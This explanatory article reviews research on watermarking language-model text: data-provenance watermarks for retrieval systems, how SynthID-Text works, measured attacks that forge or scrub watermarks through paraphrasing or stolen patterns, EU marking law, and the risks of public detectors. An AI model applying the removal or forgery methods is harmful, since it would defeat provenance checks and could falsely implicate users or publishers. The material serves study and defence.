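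Owners with few documents can ask several questions about each. Four questions about each of 25 documents worked about as well as one question about each of 100. The signal weakens if the operator has copied only part of the owner's collection. With Llama 3.1 70B, the test still detected copying when the operator had only a fifth of the documents, but with GPT-3.5 and a defensive prompt, it began to make errors when a fifth were missing.

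### Limits on the owner's side

Ward requires the owner to publish a machine's rewording of a document, and it cannot protect documents that are already public in their original form. GPT-4o rated the rephrased articles almost as highly as the originals on average, at 0.898 against 0.903, but individual articles can still contain serious errors. In the original article about Zhao Wei, the founder's vision proves the investors' doubts "unfounded", but in the watermarked version that the lab printed as an example, it ends up "validating the doubts". A newspaper would have to check every article for such reversals.

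Some kinds of text leave little room for rewording. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues at Meta tested this kind of rewording with several watermarks in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025). They got strong watermark signals and faithful paraphrases for books and Wikipedia articles, but had much less success with computer code, which must still work after rewording.

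The owner must also base the questions on the original, unmarked documents so that the questions don't contain the watermark. When the lab based its questions on the watermarked versions, false accusations increased sharply, presumably because a model tends to repeat the words of a question in its answer.

Pooling also magnifies small errors in the assumed chance level. Some word sequences are much more common than others, and a key may by chance colour many of the common ones green. If ordinary text were 26% green under the owner's key instead of 25%, an innocent system would reach z = 4.6 over 40,000 tokens. Fernandez and colleagues warn that counting repeated sequences only once may not be enough to prevent this. They tried 50 keys for each configuration, chose the one whose p-values on unmarked text came closest to the theoretical values, and checked the chosen keys on 1.5 million Wikipedia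 documents. An owner who intends to sue an operator would be wise to test keys this way before publishing.

### Rewriting by the operator

An operator could also remove the watermark by having a model rewrite the documents. The lab did not test this. It argued that the operator cannot tell which documents carry a watermark and would have to rewrite all of them, which might cost more than paying for the data.

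In *Who Stole Your Data?*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2025) first confirmed that Ward makes no mistakes with overlapping facts on four newer models, including GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3. They then had the operator's system completely rewrite the articles it drew on, using as few of the original words as possible. Ward missed all ten cases of copying on three of the models and six of ten on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cost is also less of an obstacle to rewriting than it seems, since an operator can rewrite each document once and keep the result, or rewrite only what the search returns.

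Their remedy is to add a second layer to the watermark. Before applying the red-green pattern, the owner inserts a few related details that the original document did not contain, and later asks questions that only a reader of the altered version should be able to answer. This detected all ten cases on every model despite the rewriting. An operator can respond by filtering out documents with facts that seem out of place. Filtering cut the second layer's success on its own to between four and eight cases in ten, but the red-green layer made up for this loss. However, Liu and colleagues tested rewriting and filtering separately, and an operator that did both would weaken both layers at once. Many publishers would also be reluctant to add material to their articles for a watermark.

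In *Rent-a-RAG*, Goultiaev Tolstokorov, Mouratidis and colleagues (2026) put the watermark into the meaning of sentences instead of their wording. They also address a second limit of Ward, which gives one verdict for a whole collection. In a marketplace where several owners license documents to the same operator, one answer may draw on documents from several owners, and each owner wants a verdict on its own. Their method, DirBucket, uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text as a point in space. For each sentence, the owner generates many paraphrases and keeps those whose embeddings lean slightly in a secret direction. An auditor later matches passages of the answers to the owners' documents and tests whether the passages' embeddings lean the same way.

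In a test that divided FARAD's articles among six owners, DirBucket detected reuse in all 30 audits within 23 answers and never implicated the wrong owner. It also detected all 30 after a model had rewritten the answers to remove distinctive phrases. Cutting the answers to a quarter of their length reduced detections to 24, but GPT-4o, as a judge, preferred the full answers 71% of the time. The auditor needs the owners' keys and access to their documents, whereas Ward lets owners keep both private. Like Ward, DirBucket relies on paraphrasing, so it is unsuitable for contracts, statutes and quotations, where the exact wording matters.

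A positive result from either method shows that watermarked text reached the model, but not how it got there. The operator may have copied it from the owner, bought it from a reseller, or found it reposted on another site. Goultiaev Tolstokorov and colleagues advise treating an audit as statistical evidence for people to weigh, not as automatic proof of infringement.

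## How do deployed watermarks and the rules that require them hold up?

The lab first developed its attacks on research schemes. In 2024 Google DeepMind introduced a commercial watermark, SynthID-Text, in the Gemini app and website, described it in *Nature* and released the code. That December, Jovanović and colleagues tested their methods for detecting, forging and scrubbing watermarks on SynthID-Text.

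### How SynthID-Text marks a text

SynthID-Text uses the secret key and the preceding tokens, four by default, to give every token in the vocabulary a series of random scores, each 0 or 1. It chooses the next token by a knockout tournament. The program draws candidates from the model's own probabilities, pairs them up, keeps the higher-scoring one in each pair and breaks ties at random. The winners meet in the next round, which uses the next score in the series. A tournament typically has 30 rounds, which would require a billion candidates per token, so the program calculates the outcome directly.

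One round changes a token's probability from p to p(1 + g − G), where g is the token's score and G is the combined probability of all tokens that score 1. Suppose the model would describe the weather as "overcast" 60% of the time and "grey" 40% of the time. If only "grey" scores 1, its probability rises to 0.4 × (1 + 1 − 0.4) = 64%. If only "overcast" scores 1, the probability of "grey" falls to 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 16%. These two cases are equally likely and average to 40%, so the watermark favours neither word on average. But the chosen tokens score 1 more often than they would by chance, and the detector looks for this surplus.

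Like other cached schemes, SynthID-Text leaves a token unmarked when its context recurs, but its cache covers only the current answer.

### The lab's tests

Sending thousands of similar prompts to the Gemini app was impractical, so the lab ran SynthID-Text on its own copy of Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. The results therefore apply to the algorithm under default settings, not to Gemini itself. The lab also did not adapt its stealing attack to SynthID-Text's tournament sampling, and a tailored attack might do better.

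The lab's red-green test detected the watermark with a p-value near zero, because a given context always favours the same tokens. The cache only makes the test harder to set up, because the tester has to estimate the context size correctly. If the row of repeated digits is too long, the same context recurs and the cache switches the watermark off.

Forging the watermark was much harder. The table shows how each design choice affected the success rate, starting from an ordinary red-green scheme. As before, a forgery had to be well written and pass a detector with a false positive rate of one in 1,000.

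| Scheme | Answers collected | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| Red-green, context of three tokens | 30,000 | 82% |
| Red-green, context of four tokens | 30,000 | 15% |
| The same with a tournament | 30,000 | 9% |
| The same with a cache (SynthID-Text) | 30,000 | 4% |
| SynthID-Text | 90,000 | 15% |
| SynthID-Text with the Bayesian detector | 90,000 | 5% |

The longer context made the largest difference. The researchers suspect that the tournament helps because their attack assumes that all green tokens get the same bonus, which is not true under the tournament. The cache leaves more of each answer unmarked, so the attacker learns less from it. Collecting three times as many answers made up for both changes. The Bayesian detector, an alternative that Google DeepMind also describes, is trained on the model's watermarked answers and on human text. It therefore partly detects the model's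 own style, which a forger using another model does not reproduce. The lab's forgery test also worked well on 2,000 attempts to spoof SynthID-Text when given enough text.

The paraphraser Dipper scrubbed SynthID-Text's watermark from more than 90% of texts of about 1,000 tokens without any stolen information, and from nearly 100% with it. On two red-green schemes, Dipper alone had succeeded on only 2% and 26% of texts. The main cause is again SynthID-Text's long context. If a paraphrase replaces 30% of the words at random, the chance that a token and the four before it all survive is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. With a context of one token, it would be 49%. SynthID-Text thus fits the old trade-off between spoofing and scrubbing better than the schemes the lab attacked earlier.

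*Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, ICLR 2026) proves that detecting the watermark by a plain average of the scores is vulnerable to additional tournament rounds, and presents a black-box attack based on this weakness. Earlier rounds eliminate most of the alternatives, so later rounds have less influence and their scores dilute the average. The lab's tests used a weighted average, which gives later rounds less weight, so the proof does not directly apply to them.

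### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificial. The technical solutions they use must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible".

In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) explains that robustness includes resistance to deliberate attacks as well as ordinary changes. A mark without a means of detecting it does not satisfy the law. Source code, very short outputs and standard editing such as grammar correction are exempt. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

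The marking obligation took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that entered into force a few days earlier, extended the deadline to 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market, as the European Commission confirms.

Providers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the part on marking. Providers that do not follow the code must show compliance by other means.

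For most content that can circulate online, signatories must use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, which signatories must apply to any free-form text longer than 200 tokens. They must test whether the watermark survives paraphrasing, word substitution and translation into another language and back, and how well it resists attempts to copy or remove it. They must also measure whether their systems can recognise a watermark that somebody has tampered with to misrepresent a text's origin. The lab designed its forgery test to do this, but the test misses many 500-token forgeries, and a 200-token text contains even less evidence.

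The Code calls for low error rates but doesn't set a figure. Until common benchmarks exist, companies may use internal ones, subject to review by the authorities. A text watermark can therefore probably comply even if a paraphraser usually removes it, as long as nothing substantially better is technically feasible. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors interoperable, for example by adopting a common method for sending a text to the right provider's detector.

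California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, is narrower. It requires large providers to mark images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool, but it does not cover text. The state enacted it in 2024 and later postponed its start date from January 2026.

### What the companies now mark

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for Claude, according to its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). The company applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it to Europe. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that support the text watermark, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words.

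Anthropic found in internal tests no effect of watermarking on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's answers. It also cites Google DeepMind's experiment on live Gemini traffic, in which users' ratings of watermarked and ordinary answers did not differ significantly. Anthropic acknowledges that detection works poorly on short passages and on factual text or code with few interchangeable words. It expects the watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

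The ETH researchers did not test Claude's watermark. In its announcement, Anthropic says that the key and "a few words that come before" determine word choice, but it does not give the context size, the number of rounds or the type of detector. Each of these affects how easily someone can forge or remove the mark, so the lab's percentages may not hold for Claude.

Google announced its text watermark for the Gemini app and website only. Consistent with this, Jovanović and colleagues found no reliable evidence of it in the Gemini 1.5 API in late 2024. In August 2026, before the December deadline for older systems, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported that OpenAI's watermarking covered mainly images and audio, not text.

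### What a detector's answer can prove

A missing mark does not show that a human wrote the text. The writer may have used an unmarked model or a paraphraser, and each company's detector recognises only that company's key. If half of 1,000 essays are machine-written and the detector finds a mark in 60% of those, it leaves 700 essays unflagged, of which 200 (29%) are machine-written.

A detected mark shows that a model probably processed the text, but according to Anthropic it cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this." The European Commission lists AI translation among the minor alterations that need no mark, but Claude marks its translations because it chooses every word. If a journalist writes an article in Polish and has Claude translate it, the English version could therefore test positive. Proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's words for the mark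 to be detected, though this depends on the length of the text and the number of changes.

Someone may also have altered a genuine answer, for instance by inserting a person's name into an insulting sentence. This is easier than stealing the watermark because it requires only one watermarked text.

Forgery is more serious if the watermark identifies the user, because someone could incriminate a customer by altering a single answer the customer had published.

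Such marks are also more prone to accidental matches. Suppose a provider gives each of a million customers a separate key and checks a text against all of them. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000 per key, every text would match about 1,000 innocent customers. To keep the chance of any false match at about one in 1,000, the rate per key has to be one in a billion. For a red-green watermark, this raises the z-score threshold from 3.1 to about 6, which requires nearly four times as much text at the same share of green tokens.

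Article 50 is meant to reveal how a text was made, not to identify its creator. The European Commission advises against marking systems that process information about the creator, and Claude's mark contains no information about the user.

These limits matter less when the user isn't trying to hide anything. A student who pastes in an unedited answer, or a spammer who posts thousands of them, leaves the mark intact. The detector tests for a secret key, which tools that judge style lack, so its false positive rate can be set in advance. The lab itself called the deployment of SynthID-Text "a major milestone for watermarking research".

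### Who should have the detector?

The European Commission's Code generally requires free public detectors but makes an exception for plain text. Because text watermarks are less reliable, signatories may restrict text detectors to verified experts such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers until better methods are established. Anthropic offers its text detector in a private preview to such organisations and to selected companies that need it for their own compliance.

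Keeping a detector secret is supposed to prevent attackers from editing a text until they get the result they want. In October 2026, researchers at Meta and the University of Maryland measured how much access to a detector would help attackers in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026). They tried to remove watermarks from answers averaging 360 tokens and to add them to human-written text, either by rephrasing the whole text or by replacing 10% of the words. The table shows the range of success rates across four watermarks, at a false positive rate of one in 1,000.

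| Attack | No detector | Yes/no detector | Detector that scores every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 70–95% | 81–99% | 99.5–100% |
| Removal by word edits | 1.5–34% | 1.6–40% | 16–99% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0–0.4% | 0.3–1.1% | 6–79% |
| Forgery by word edits | 0.1–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% | 1–56% |

A detector that scores every token is dangerous, especially because it makes forgery possible. Publishing the exact p-value is about as risky, since an attacker can change one token and see how the value changes. A yes/no answer adds little risk because it mainly helps someone removing a watermark know when to stop, and rephrasing the text already removes the watermark most of the time without a detector.

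As a safeguard, Milis and colleagues propose splitting the watermark between two keys. For each token, the program picks one of the keys at random. The provider publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other secret. In an untouched text, the evidence under the two keys should be about equal. An attacker who relies on the public detector changes only the public half, so the provider computes

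T = S_pub − S_priv,

where the two terms are the text's total scores under the public and private keys. A strongly positive T suggests forgery, and a strongly negative one suggests removal. To find out how large a difference chance could produce, the provider randomly flips the signs of the token-by-token differences many times and recalculates the sum.

The test caught most forgeries by attackers who didn't know about it. Attackers who did know could keep the two halves close by pushing the public score only slightly past the threshold. When they had access to the public key's token scores, up to 45% of the forgeries they made by editing words passed both of the provider's tests, compared with at most 6% of those they made by rephrasing. The split therefore limits the damage from a fully transparent detector but doesn't make such a detector safe.

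It also doesn't stop a forger who learns the watermark from a collection of answers, because they imitate both halves equally. In the Meta experiments, this attack worked on most texts when the context was two tokens long, but on at most 3% when it was three. Context size is not the only factor, since the lab reached 82% against a three-token red-green scheme. The Meta team used a different type of watermark, which preserves the model's probabilities on average.

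Even a low success rate could be a problem if the forger can check the results with a public detector. At 4%, the lab's rate for SynthID-Text with 30,000 answers, a forger would need about 25 attempts on average to get one good forgery, but couldn't identify it without a detector. A detector that only answers yes or no would be enough, and a query limit would do little to prevent 25 queries. The table does not cover a forger who has both a learned watermark and a public detector.

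Cryptographers have instead proposed embedding in the text a digital signature that anyone can check but only the provider can create. According to Milis and colleagues, no such scheme is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once. Some work only if a continuous stretch of the text survives unchanged.

### Models that anyone can download

All of these schemes rely on the provider controlling the program that chooses the tokens. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, users run this program themselves and can remove the watermarking step. The developer therefore has to put the watermark in the parameters, for instance by training the model to imitate watermarked text.

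Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues tested open-source watermarks of this kind in 2025. The watermarks did not reliably survive some common modifications, including further training (fine-tuning), merging with another model, and storing the parameters at lower precision. Users make these changes to adapt a model to a task or run it on a cheaper computer, so a watermark can disappear without anyone attacking it.

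The lab's fingerprinting method solves the easier problem of showing that somebody's service runs on a developer's model. The developer trains the model to watermark its answers only in one subject or language, such as French, and later tests many of those answers together, so even a weakened signal can be enough. The method does not help a reader with a single English text.

According to the European Commission, anyone who offers a complete AI system must comply with Article 50, even if the system is free and open source. A developer who publishes only a model has no such duty, though the Commission encourages developers to build in marking. A company that builds a public chatbot on an open-weight model must therefore mark its answers, while someone who downloads the same model to write essays at home can produce unmarked text.
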